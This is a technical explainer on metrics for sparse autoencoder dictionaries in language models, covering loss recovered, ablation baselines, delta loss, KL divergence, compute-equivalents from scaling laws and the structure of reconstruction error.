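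Within one site, the score ranks dictionaries correctly if the model and text stay the same, because every dictionary then has the same denominator. But near the top of the scale, scores differ little even when delta losses differ a lot. On the residual stream at layer 20, a gated dictionary and an older ReLU design both used about 28 active latents per token. The gated dictionary scored 98.5 per cent with a delta loss of 0.25 nats, while the ReLU dictionary scored 97.2 per cent with a delta loss of 0.49 nats, nearly twice as much.

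A harsh baseline does not guarantee a high score either. ReLU dictionaries on the residual stream after the last layer recovered between 39 and 62 per cent of the loss.

### Zero or mean ablation

Gao and colleagues object to the zero baseline because zeroing the residual stream causes such a high loss that even a very poor explanation of the model's behaviour can score well. The baseline also gives a dictionary credit for reproducing whatever is constant in the activations, much as dividing by the squared norm does for explained variance. One of the ReLU dictionaries that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on the MLP output of layer 6 recovered 42 per cent of the loss with an L0 of only 0.2. On at least four-fifths of tokens, no latent was active and the decoder output only its bias, which is a fixed vector.

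Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a dataset, so a dictionary that always outputs that average scores zero. *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance*, a forum post, divides the increase in loss from splicing in the dictionary by the increase from mean ablation and calls the result the "performance hit". The hit is 0 for a perfect dictionary and approaches 1 as a dictionary becomes so sparse that it uses no latents. Some people set all the latents to zero instead of using the mean, which the post treats as nearly the same. The results can differ because setting the latents to zero leaves the decoder's bias, which may not equal the mean. The bias also varies between dictionaries, so two dictionaries at the same site would be measured against different baselines.

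Zero ablation has the practical advantages of keeping new scores comparable with those Anthropic published earlier and needing no further specification. Mean ablation requires choosing a dataset and which of its tokens to include. Start-of-text tokens with very large norms, which distort FVU, could also shift the mean.

In the example with losses of 2 and 3 nats, a mean-ablated loss of 6 would turn the score of 91 per cent into

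$$1 - \frac{3 - 2}{6 - 2} = 75\%.$$

This standard is stricter, but it doesn't make scores from different sites comparable. Lieberum and colleagues note that mean-ablating the residual stream raises the loss far more than mean-ablating a single layer, for the same reason that errors in the stream do more harm.

The mean baseline can also fail outright. At the attention output of layer 27 in Gemma-7B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that mean ablation lowered the loss below that of the intact model. They connect this with their data, which was not identical to Gemma's training data. The denominator is then negative, so a dictionary that raised the loss above the intact model's would score above 100 per cent. With the zero baseline, a ReLU dictionary at the same site whose L0 rounded to 0.0 scored 121 per cent, presumably because its output was close to the mean.

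Publishing the raw losses makes it unnecessary to settle the dispute. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' tables give the original, spliced and zero-ablated loss for each dictionary, so anyone can calculate the delta loss or divide by a different baseline. A mean-based score would still require running the model again, because the tables don't include mean-ablated losses.

### Delta loss, KL divergence and raw loss

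Lieberum and colleagues use delta loss as their main metric for Gemma Scope and FVU as a secondary one. Delta loss needs no ablation baseline, and a nat means the same at every site. But it gives no reference point for how much damage is a lot. If an attention dictionary has a delta loss of 0.01, it may be accurate, or the model may hardly use that layer. At layer 13 of Gemma-7B, a dictionary that output only zeros would have a delta loss of just 0.014. Delta loss is therefore a good measure of how much splicing raises the model's loss, but judging the dictionary also requires knowing how much removing the activation would raise it.

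The raw spliced loss is even harder to interpret by itself. A loss of 3 nats could be very bad for one model and normal for another, and the same model has different losses on different text. The spliced loss becomes useful when compared with the original loss.

Delta loss also considers only the probability of the token that came next. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole prediction. If the original model gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and the spliced model gives it $q(v)$, the divergence at that position is

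$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

The KL divergence between the two models' predictions is never negative, and it is zero only when the predictions are identical. Suppose the original model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the spliced model gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the first token comes next, the delta loss is zero because both models gave that token the same probability, but the KL divergence is about 0.04 nats because the other two probabilities differ.

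If the original model had generated the text by sampling from its own predictions, the expected delta loss would equal the expected KL divergence. Real text differs from what the model predicts, so a distorted prediction can do better on it, either by luck or by correcting a systematic mistake. This is how the attention dictionaries at layer 27 could lower the loss. The KL divergence would still be above zero, because the predictions changed. KL divergence is therefore the better measure of how much of a model a dictionary captures, since reproducing the model includes reproducing its mistakes. Delta loss is better suited to measuring how much predictive skill is left.

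Benchmarks and papers differ in which of these they report. Besides the zero-ablation score, Karvonen and colleagues include KL divergence, the change in cross-entropy loss, mean squared error and explained variance. Gao and colleagues measure KL divergence and delta loss. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), which arranges latents in a tree of general and more specific concepts, reports variance explained and a second measure, called "downstream loss" in one place and "cross-entropy explained" in another. A lower value would be better if this measure is a loss, but a higher value would be better if it is the cross-entropy explained.

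*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a similar ambiguity. It reports "Delta LM loss", which in Gemma Scope means a rise in loss, but describes it as how much of the model's performance can be recovered. This affects how to read one of its main findings, that dictionaries on the attention outputs of Qwen3 models recovered performance less well than those on the MLP or the residual stream. The finding seems to contradict Gemma Scope, where dictionaries on the residual stream did worst. The paper suggests that attention activations depend more on context, so errors in them may do more harm.

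If the reported quantity is a share of the loss recovered from an ablation, the Qwen3 and Gemma results may not conflict. In Gemma-7B at layer 13, the attention dictionary in the table also has the lowest recovered share, even though it increases the model's loss the least. If the quantity is a plain difference in loss, the two model families differ. The sites also differ slightly, because the Qwen3 dictionaries reconstruct the attention output after the layer's final linear transformation and the Gemma Scope dictionaries reconstruct it before.

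### Where unexplained variance and loss part

FVU depends on the length of the error vector, while the loss also depends on its direction. For a small error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ at one token, the change in loss is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx -\mathbf{g}^\top \mathbf{e} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{e}^\top H\, \mathbf{e}.$$

The vector $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as the activation moves in each direction. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature, or how those rates change. For example, an activation with two entries might have zero gradient and a curvature of 10 along the first entry and 0.1 along the second. An error of 0.3 in the first entry then raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 \times 0.09 = 0.45$ nats, while the same error in the second raises it by 0.0045 nats. Both errors add the same amount to FVU because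 both have a squared length of 0.09.

FVU also divides the squared error by the variance at its own site, so it does not show how much that site matters to the rest of the model. Suppose the residual stream has a variance of 100, one layer's output has a variance of 4, and a dictionary at each site leaves 20 per cent unexplained. The residual stream dictionary then adds a squared error of 20 to the stream, while the layer output dictionary adds 0.8. Lieberum and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma 2, where FVU was similar across sites but delta loss was higher on the residual stream.

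The two metrics can rank sites in opposite orders. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, dictionaries on the attention outputs of Qwen3 4B explained a high share of the variance, and those on the MLP outputs of the intermediate layers explained notably less, but the MLP dictionaries preserved performance better. Doubling L0 in Qwen3 1.7B hardly changed explained variance but generally improved performance after splicing. The extra latents must have helped reconstruct something that made up little of the variance but affected the later layers.

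Reconstruction errors can also have little effect on the loss. When Lieberum and colleagues applied dictionaries trained on the base model to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, FVU worsened more than loss did. They suggest that the dictionaries miss features that chat training added. If so, a low delta loss is weak reassurance for someone studying what chat training changed, because the missing features may be the ones they are looking for.

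Under controlled conditions FVU and loss do move together. Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed, varied only the size of the dictionary, and found that both delta loss and KL divergence followed a power law in the mean squared error:

$$\Delta L \approx a \cdot \text{MSE}^{\,b}.$$

This is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. Halving the error divides the delta loss by $2^b$, whatever the starting error. A researcher who has measured a few dictionaries of one kind could therefore estimate the delta loss of another of that kind from its error alone.

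The constants don't apply to other dictionary designs. Gao and colleagues compared designs on GPT-2 small with 128 active latents per token, and found that TopK dictionaries had a lower delta loss than the others at the same mean squared error. Replacing an older design with TopK therefore lowers the delta loss by more than one would predict from the drop in mean squared error.

The relationship no longer holds when someone changes the number of active latents after training. If a TopK dictionary trained with $k$ active latents is run with $k'$ instead, the squared error continues to fall as $k'$ rises slightly above $k$. As $k'$ rises further, the error grows substantially, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a kind of overfitting to the trained value. The model's loss is affected less, which implies that much of the added error lies in directions to which the later layers are less sensitive.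 The power law therefore describes how dictionaries of one design improve as they grow, and can't be used as a general rule for converting FVU into loss.

### What a report has to state

A loss recovered figure converts into a delta loss if the report also gives the original and zero-ablated losses:

$$\Delta L = (1 - R)\,(L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}).$$

The score under mean ablation is one minus the ratio of this delta loss to $L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{orig}}$. The original, spliced, zero-ablated and mean-ablated losses on the same text are therefore enough to convert between all the loss-based scores except KL divergence.

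The losses need to be reported to several decimal places, and so does any score reported in their place. On the residual stream at layer 13 of Gemma-7B, one percentage point of loss recovered is 0.28 nats, so a score rounded to 98 per cent could mean a delta loss between 0.42 and 0.70 nats.

A reader also needs to know how the researchers obtained the losses:

- the model, the layer and the exact point at which the reconstruction goes in, including whether an attention output comes before or after the final linear transformation;
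- the dataset, the length of the texts and the number of tokens;
- which tokens the researchers spliced and which they counted in the average. Lieberum and colleagues left start-of-text tokens out of training, so their dictionaries have had no practice at rebuilding them, and splicing at those positions could harm every token that follows;
- for a mean baseline, the data behind the mean and whether it includes special tokens;
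- the number of latents and the L0 during the evaluation, which may differ from the L0 in training.

Even with all of this, some conversions are impossible. FVU has to be measured separately, with its own denominator, because losses don't determine how far a reconstruction is from the activation. KL divergence requires the full predictions of both models, and expressing the damage as an amount of training compute requires the losses of smaller models from the same family.

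## How is a model with a dictionary spliced in matched to a smaller model?

A delta loss of 0.1 nats can be trivial for one language model and serious for another. One way to put it on a common scale is to find how much training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training) an ordinary model needs to reach the spliced model's loss, then divide that by the original model's training compute. This ratio is the compute-equivalent. If the original took $10^{24}$ operations to train and an ordinary model reaches the spliced model's loss after $10^{23}$, the compute-equivalent is 10 per cent. Unlike loss recovered, this measure needs no ablation baseline.

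### The GPT-4 result

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed the measure in June 2024 and reported one value. Their largest dictionary had 16 million latents, of which 7 per cent were dead. They trained it on activations for 40 billion tokens, taken from GPT-4's residual stream five sixths of the way through the network. They wanted a layer near the end, where they expected many features, but not so near that the activations would be specialised for predicting the next token.

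With the dictionary spliced in, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Gao and colleagues also report in a footnote, for completeness, that the dictionary recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss relative to zero ablation.

This result comes from one dictionary at one layer, so it shows no trend. Longer training would probably have improved it, but Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train the dictionary until its error stopped falling. The texts were also only 64 tokens long, too short to test whether splicing damages GPT-4's handling of long documents. Gao and colleagues say that such texts may also be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviours.

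OpenAI had a suitable series of models for the comparison, which increase in size and share GPT-4's architecture and training set-up. It did not publish GPT-4's original, spliced or zero-ablated loss, so nobody outside OpenAI can recompute either score. Readers can still work out what kind of numbers would produce both scores.

### From a rise in loss to a share of compute

When developers train larger models on more data, the loss falls along a fairly predictable curve towards a floor. The floor exists because text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect model. The distance between a model's loss and the floor is its reducible loss. If training compute is $C$, a common form for the curve is

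$$L(C) = E + k\,C^{-g},$$

where $E$ is the floor and $k$ and $g$ are constants. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) fits this form to the best models that each of several families produces at each level of compute.

Write $r$ for the original model's reducible loss, so $r = kC^{-g}$. Splicing raises the loss by $\Delta L$. An ordinary model with compute $C'$ matches the spliced model if

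$$k\,C'^{-g} = r + \Delta L.$$

Dividing by $kC^{-g} = r$ removes $k$ and gives

$$\left(\frac{C'}{C}\right)^{-g} = \frac{r + \Delta L}{r}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{r}{r + \Delta L}\right)^{1/g}.$$

The share of compute therefore depends on three things: the delta loss, the reducible loss and the exponent $g$.

The usual source for the exponent is the paper that introduced the model Chinchilla. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, to find the best way of dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more data. For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens they fitted

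$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The first term is the floor in nats, the second is the cost of having a finite model, and the third is the cost of having finite data. Training compute is roughly $6ND$. If a developer always divides the budget in the way that minimises the loss, which is called compute-optimal training, the second and third terms fall at the same rate, and

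$$g = \frac{0.34 \times 0.28}{0.34 + 0.28} \approx 0.154.$$

This exponent agrees with the value of about 0.15 that people often assume. Its inverse is about 6.5, and this large power is why a small increase in loss causes a large drop in compute-equivalent. Raising the reducible loss by 10 per cent cuts the compute-equivalent to 54 per cent of its original value, and raising it by 43 per cent cuts it to a tenth.

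### The same rise in two models

The following numbers are illustrative and are not OpenAI's. Suppose splicing raises the loss by 0.13 nats. If the original model's reducible loss is 0.3 nats, the share of compute is

$$\left(\frac{0.3}{0.43}\right)^{6.5} \approx 10\%.$$

If the reducible loss is 1 nat, the share is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1.13}\right)^{6.5} \approx 45\%.$$

Both reducible losses are realistic, but for models of very different sizes. The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues gives about 0.25 nats for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It gives about 0.85 nats for a compute-optimal model with 1 billion parameters, so a model with a reducible loss of 1 nat would be somewhat smaller. A better model is closer to the floor, and its last 0.13 nats of improvement took more compute.

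A rise of 0.13 nats also corresponds to 98.2 per cent of the loss recovered if zero ablation raises the loss by about 7.2 nats, because $0.13 / 7.2 \approx 1.8\%$. The two GPT-4 scores can therefore describe the same small rise in loss. One compares it with the damage from zero-ablating the residual stream, and the other with what GPT-4 still had left to learn.

If GPT-4's exponent is close to 0.154, the two published scores also give approximate ratios between the unpublished losses. A compute-equivalent of 10 per cent means that the delta loss is about 43 per cent of the reducible loss, and a loss recovered of 98.2 per cent means that the delta loss is 1.8 per cent of the rise in loss from zero ablation. The reducible loss is therefore about 4 per cent of the zero-ablation rise. For example, if zeroing GPT-4's residual stream raises the loss by 10 nats, the delta loss is 0.18 nats and the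 reducible loss is about 0.42 nats.

### A tenth of the compute is not a tenth of the size

Under compute-optimal training, a model with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute would have about a third as many parameters and be trained on about a third as much data. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. In two of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used, the best numbers of parameters and tokens both scale almost exactly with the square root of compute, and $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$. By this rule, a model with a tenth of Chinchilla's compute would have 22 billion parameters and be trained on 440 billion tokens.

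The third method, which produced the fitted formula, gives a slightly different division of 35 per cent of the parameters and 28 per cent of the data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows where the difference comes from. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is proportional to

$$C^{(\alpha - \beta)/(\alpha + \beta)},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the exponents for parameters and tokens. Equal exponents keep the ratio constant. With 0.34 and 0.28, a tenfold cut in compute lowers it by a fifth.

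### Converting a dictionary with published losses

The losses that Rajamanoharan and colleagues published for Gemma-7B can be used to match the model with a dictionary spliced in to a smaller model. The original loss was 2.543 nats. One residual-stream dictionary at layer 13 raised it by 0.106 nats (with an L0 of 31.8), and another at the same layer raised it by 0.47 nats (with an L0 of 5.4). The conversion also depends on the loss floor, which is unknown.

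The table applies the formula with $g = 0.154$ and five floors. The floor of 1.69 comes from Hoffmann and colleagues. The floor of 1.87 comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which refitted the same kind of curve to C4, a public collection of web text. The other three are hypothetical.

| Assumed floor | Gemma-7B's reducible loss | Compute share, L0 of 31.8 | Compute share, L0 of 5.4 |
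|---|---|---|---|
| 1.69 | 0.85 | 47% | 6% |
| 1.87 | 0.67 | 39% | 3% |
| 2.1 | 0.44 | 25% | 0.9% |
| 2.3 | 0.24 | 9% | 0.09% |
| 2.4 | 0.14 | 3% | 0.008% |

The estimate for the first dictionary falls from almost half to a thirtieth, even though its delta loss stays the same. For the sparser dictionary, the estimate varies by nearly three orders of magnitude.

The two published floors are probably too low for Gemma. With a floor of 1.69, Gemma-7B's reducible loss would be 0.85 nats, which the formula gives for a compute-optimal model of only 1 billion parameters. Gemma's vocabulary is another reason to expect a higher floor, since it is about eight times the size of Chinchilla's, which has 32,000 tokens. A larger vocabulary packs more text into each token, so even a perfect model would have a higher loss per token. A loss per token measured with one vocabulary therefore can't be compared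 directly with a floor measured with another.

If Gemma-7B's reducible loss is closer to 0.3 nats, the first dictionary's share is about 14 per cent. On the same assumption, the gated and ReLU dictionaries at layer 20 have shares of about 2 and 0.2 per cent, although their loss recovered differed by only 1.3 points. This tenfold ratio is less sensitive to the floor than the shares are, so the compute-equivalent can still show which of two dictionaries is much better when the floor is uncertain.

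### Bushnaq's estimate

After the GPT-4 result came out, Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, guessed more broadly that a model with one SAE spliced into its residual stream usually performs like one trained with 1 to 10 per cent of its compute, or less. He extrapolated this from Chinchilla's curves for compute-optimal training. The best published score he knew of was the 10 per cent for GPT-4, and he would have been surprised by a score as high as 50 per cent on any model that was not tiny.

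He acknowledged that this was rough. He found most papers' scores hard to convert because many reported loss recovered without giving the original loss or the baseline, so he could not rule out that some SAE did much better. He mainly objected to the scale on which papers report results. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2 nats is far worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5, but the two look the same on a linear axis. With a floor of 1 nat, the formula above gives a compute share of about 1 per cent for the first and 42 per cent for the second.

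The Gemma-7B conversions fit his guess fairly well if the reducible loss is about 0.3 nats. The layer 20 dictionaries fall inside or below his range, and the better layer 13 dictionary falls slightly above it. This is weak support, because the conversion uses the same borrowed curve as his guess and would share its errors. With a floor of 1.69, the better layer 13 dictionary would be close to the 50 per cent that he thought unlikely.

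### Later compute-equivalents

No one seems to have published a later compute-equivalent for an SAE. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still cites the GPT-4 figure from 2024 as its example of how much splicing worsens a model's predictions. The closest successor, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), reports several compute-equivalents for a different method, which decomposes a model's weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues know of no other work that reports the measure except Gao and colleagues'.

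Bushnaq and colleagues split a model's weight matrices into simple pieces, each of which should do a small part of the computation. A second network predicts how important each piece is on each token. They then run the model with the unimportant pieces weakened or switched off, much as an SAE rebuilds an activation from a few latents. They applied this to all 24 weight matrices in the layers of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. On average, 205 of the about 10,000 pieces in use mattered on a given token.

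The original model had a loss of 2.71 nats on held-out text. The table shows how well the pieces performed when they replaced it, without the leftover term that would make them sum exactly to the original weights.

| Pieces used | Loss | Compute-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones weakened by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with a predicted importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
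| Only those with a predicted importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The third row is closest to how an SAE works, because it drops everything the method labels inactive. The first row isn't sparse, so it measures only how accurately the pieces add up to the original weights.

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that their figures of 8 to 27 per cent compare well with the 10 per cent for GPT-4, since they replaced the whole model and Gao and colleagues replaced activations at one layer. But their model is much smaller than GPT-4. A small model's loss is far above its floor, so the same rise in loss is equivalent to losing a smaller share of its compute. In the second row, loss rose by 0.13 nats, as in the illustrative cases above. That left this small model with 27 per cent of its compute, whereas a model with a reducible loss of 0.3 would have kept 10 per cent. Bushnaq and colleagues also warn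 that the comparison assumes both models were about equally close to compute-optimal.

The formula can also be checked against these figures, because Bushnaq and colleagues read them off a real training curve. With a floor of 1.69, the small model's reducible loss would be 1.02 nats, and a rise of 0.13 would leave 46 per cent. The measured value was 27 per cent. For the last row, the formula gives 18 per cent and the measured value was 8. The borrowed curve therefore overestimated both values by about a factor of two, making the dictionary look better than the measurements did. The floor for this model's text and vocabulary may be higher than 1.69. The curves also differ in kind, because Bushnaq and colleagues matched the damaged model to earlier stages of its own training, not to separate smaller models.

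### Cost and the choice of comparison models

Calculating a compute-equivalent requires the losses of weaker models from the same family on the same text, and these models are expensive to train. Supporters of the measure argue that smaller models cost little compared with the large one and that many published series already include them. This argument is stronger for a developer that trained smaller models on the way to a large one, as OpenAI did, than for an outsider. Training three models with a tenth, a thirtieth and a hundredth of the large model's compute would take about 14 per cent of that compute in total.

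Bushnaq and colleagues instead matched the spliced model to a point in the original model's own training run, which needs only the loss curve that the developer recorded during training. However, developers usually reduce the training step size towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the loss partway through a long run is higher than the final loss of a run scheduled to end at that point. The spliced model will therefore match a later point in training than it should, and its compute-equivalent will be too high.

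The comparison family also has to be well trained, because a weak one can hide most of the damage done by the dictionary. Hoffmann and colleagues gave Chinchilla the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens. According to their formula, Gopher's loss should be about 0.057 nats higher than Chinchilla's. Suppose a dictionary raised Chinchilla's loss by this much. The spliced model would match Gopher, and because Gopher and Chinchilla had the same budget, its compute-equivalent would appear to be 100 per cent. Compute-optimal models would reach the same loss with about a quarter of that budget, so a comparison with them would give about 25 per cent.

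### Finding the right curve

When no suitable model family exists, people use a published scaling curve, but the published curves disagree. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate the third method of Hoffmann and colleagues and found that their fitted formula is inconsistent with the results of their other two methods. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that the published constants were rounded enough to bias predictions significantly. The refit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* has both exponents at about 0.353, which makes $g$ about 0.176. With that value, the result for the illustrative case with a reducible loss of 0.3 nats becomes 13 per cent instead of 10. At least over this range, the exponent affects the result much less than the floor does.

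A researcher with a real family of models can avoid both problems by interpolating between a model with slightly higher loss than the spliced model and one with slightly lower loss. This gives the compute-equivalent without an estimate of the floor or the exponent. The objection about curves therefore applies much more to conversions like the one for Gemma-7B than to a direct match within a family. It also does not affect the ranking of dictionaries for one model on one text, because any falling curve puts them in the same order as delta loss does.

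### Models trained past the compute-optimal point

The formula assumes that the original model was compute-optimal, but many current models are not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that developers often train a small model on far more than the compute-optimal ratio of roughly 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run. Training such a model uses more compute than was needed to reach its loss, so it is unclear what a match should hold constant.

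The table covers Chinchilla and a hypothetical model with 7 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, or about 1,400 tokens per parameter. It assumes that a dictionary raises the loss of each by 0.13 nats. The entries, calculated from the fitted formula, give the compute that different comparison models need as a share of what the original actually used.

| Comparison | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 7 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens |
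|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal model, before splicing | 84% | 55% |
| Compute-optimal model, after splicing | 5% | 5% |
| Same number of parameters, fewer tokens | 12% | 5% |
| Same number of tokens, fewer parameters | 6% | 21% |

The first row would be 100 per cent if the measure reflected only the dictionary. The hypothetical model scores 55 per cent with no dictionary because a compute-optimal model could have reached its loss with about half the compute. (Chinchilla scores 84 per cent because the fitted formula gives a somewhat smaller optimal model than the other two methods do.) The last row shows an alternative that Bushnaq also suggested, which keeps the training data fixed and measures how much smaller the model could have been. For the hypothetical model it gives 21 per cent, four times as much as reducing the data does. Removing the last few trillion training tokens saves a lot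 of compute and raises the loss only slightly, whereas removing parameters raises the loss quickly.

One fix is to divide by the compute that a compute-optimal model would need to match the original model without the dictionary. A perfect dictionary then always scores 100 per cent, and the hypothetical model scores 8 per cent. This removes the penalty for inefficient training but still depends on the fitted curve, which is least reliable for inefficiently trained models. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* found that models keep improving in extremely long training runs, but more slowly than the fitted curves predict. It also found that no single set of constants fitted the longest runs of its smallest models well.

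A direct match within a model family handles this better if all the members were trained on a similar number of tokens per parameter. If they were all trained on the same total number of tokens, as in some series, the match is an answer to the question in the last row of the table. A compute-equivalent therefore needs to be reported with the parameter and training token counts of the comparison models, just as loss recovered needs to be reported with its baseline.

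### Comparing different parts of a model

Another objection is that compute-equivalents, like delta losses, are not comparable between sites. An attention dictionary usually scores better than a residual stream dictionary, even if it reconstructs its activations less accurately. One reply is that any measure based on behaviour has this problem, because different parts of a model carry different amounts of information. Another is to rescale the score by comparing the compute lost by splicing in the dictionary with the compute lost by removing the site.

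At the attention output of layer 13 in Gemma-7B, the dictionary raised the loss by 0.005 nats and zero ablation raised it by 0.014. With a floor of 2.2, the compute share is 91 per cent for the dictionary and 77 per cent for zero ablation. Measured in orders of magnitude, the dictionary avoids about 64 per cent of the compute reduction from zero ablation. This equals its ordinary loss recovered, so rescaling adds almost nothing here, because the curve is nearly straight over such small changes.

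For the residual stream at the same layer, rescaling against zero ablation does not work. Zero ablation there leaves the model worse than uniform guessing, and no amount of training compute corresponds to a loss worse than an untrained model's. Rescaling would need a milder baseline, such as mean ablation, which would require choosing a dataset and tokens, a choice the compute-equivalent was supposed to make unnecessary.

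## What is in the part of the activations that the dictionary misses?

The error vector almost certainly contains features that have no latent in the dictionary. It probably also contains structure too dense to express as a sum of a few latents, and distortion from the dictionary's estimates of the features it does have. A larger dictionary can supply missing latents, but it may not reduce the rest of the error. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare with the error, so the evidence is indirect.

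### A floor under the error

Gao and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of different sizes on GPT-4's activations until the error stopped falling, then fitted a formula to the normalised mean squared error. For a dictionary with $n$ latents, $k$ of them active on each token, the formula is

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}.$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second does not depend on $n$, so it remains however many latents are added. Including the second term made the fit substantially better.

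Gao and colleagues' fit puts the constants $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ at $-0.50$ and $-1.32$. In the first term, the coefficients of $\ln k$, $\ln n$ and their product are $0.26$, $-0.017$ and $-0.042$. In the floor, the coefficient of $\ln k$ is $-0.085$. With 128 active latents, $\ln k$ is 4.852 and the formula reduces to

$$L(n,128) \approx 2.14\,n^{-0.221} + 0.177.$$

| Latents | Part that shrinks | Floor | Total error | Floor's share of the error |
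|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.336 | 53% |
| 1 million | 0.100 | 0.177 | 0.277 | 64% |
| 16 million | 0.054 | 0.177 | 0.231 | 76% |
| 1 billion | 0.022 | 0.177 | 0.199 | 89% |

At 16 million latents, the floor makes up about three quarters of the error. The last row extrapolates to 64 times as many latents, which remove only 14 per cent of the remaining error. Using more latents per token lowers the floor slowly, by about 6 per cent for each doubling of $k$, but the formula holds only while $k$ is small compared with the number of dimensions. The model's performance would level off too, because delta loss follows a power law in the error when L0 is fixed.

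The floor is the level that dictionaries of practical size seem to approach under one training method. It cannot be a limit on every possible dictionary, since an infinitely wide one reconstructs perfectly with a single active latent. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) also points out that Gao and colleagues fitted the law at only one layer, and examines how it varies between layers.

Gao and colleagues had been unsure whether there should be a floor. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise, which a sparse dictionary can barely compress. At 128 active latents, doubling the size of the dictionary provides at most 128 more bits about each activation. For Gaussian noise spread over 10,000 dimensions, this lowers the smallest achievable error by less than 2 per cent. Error that falls this slowly would look constant over any range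 of dictionary sizes that researchers can feasibly train.

Another possibility is that some features need more than one direction. In GPT-2, for example, one group of latents produces reconstructions of weekday names that form a circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models how a dictionary divides its latents between features that need several directions and features that need only one.

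Suppose a dictionary covers a circle with evenly spaced latents and uses the nearest one on each token. Ten latents leave about 3.2 per cent of the squared length unexplained, and twenty leave 0.8 per cent. Suppose also that the circle is present on one token in a hundred, while an equally strong ordinary feature appears on one token in a million. Each of the ten extra latents on the circle then reduces the average error by about 24 times as much as a latent for the rare feature would. Training to minimise average error would therefore tend to add latents to the circle rather than represent the rare feature.

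Michaud and colleagues study a model with a regime in which dictionaries learn far fewer features than they have latents. Their discussion of whether real dictionaries are in this regime is preliminary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that curved features alone do not establish an error floor, because more latents can keep improving the approximation. In the circle example, each doubling of the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter. Curved features could explain why dictionaries improve slowly and miss rare concepts, but an error floor would need another cause.

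### How predictable the error is

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether simple functions of the original activation could predict the dictionary's error. These functions should fail if the error is unstructured noise. They ran 329 existing dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens each. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each text, which are easier to reconstruct, and kept about 247,000 activations. They fitted the functions on 150,000 of these activations and tested them on the rest.

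Engels and colleagues estimated the squared length of the error from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Across models, layers and dictionaries, this explained between 70 and 95 per cent of the variance in squared length. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity, the length of the activation and the number of active latents, did much worse, except in the first few layers, where the token's identity did better than the weighted sum.

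Missing features would make the size of the error predictable in this way. Suppose a dictionary lacks two features with perpendicular directions, and that when present, the first always has strength 3 and the second strength 2. The error's squared length is then 0, 4, 9 or 13, depending on which features are present. Multiplying the activation's component along the first direction by 3 and its component along the second by 2, then adding the results, gives exactly these values. Real features vary in strength and overlap, so the prediction is only approximate.

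Another predictor multiplied the activation by a matrix $B$ to estimate the whole error vector. Its success varied much more, from 15 to 72 per cent of the variance explained. Predicting the whole vector is harder because the predictor has to get the error's direction right as well as its length. The error vectors were less predictable for dictionaries that were wider or had a higher L0.

The matrix was mostly predicting something other than shrinkage, although Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10 per cent shorter than the activations. If it only corrected for shrinkage, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5, which means that roughly a quarter of the prediction's squared length lay along the activation.

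Engels and colleagues also compared dictionaries of different widths at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with an L0 of about 60. Multiplying the size of a small dictionary's error on each token by a constant gave a good estimate of the size of a larger dictionary's error. Widening a dictionary therefore reduces the error without much changing which tokens have the largest errors.

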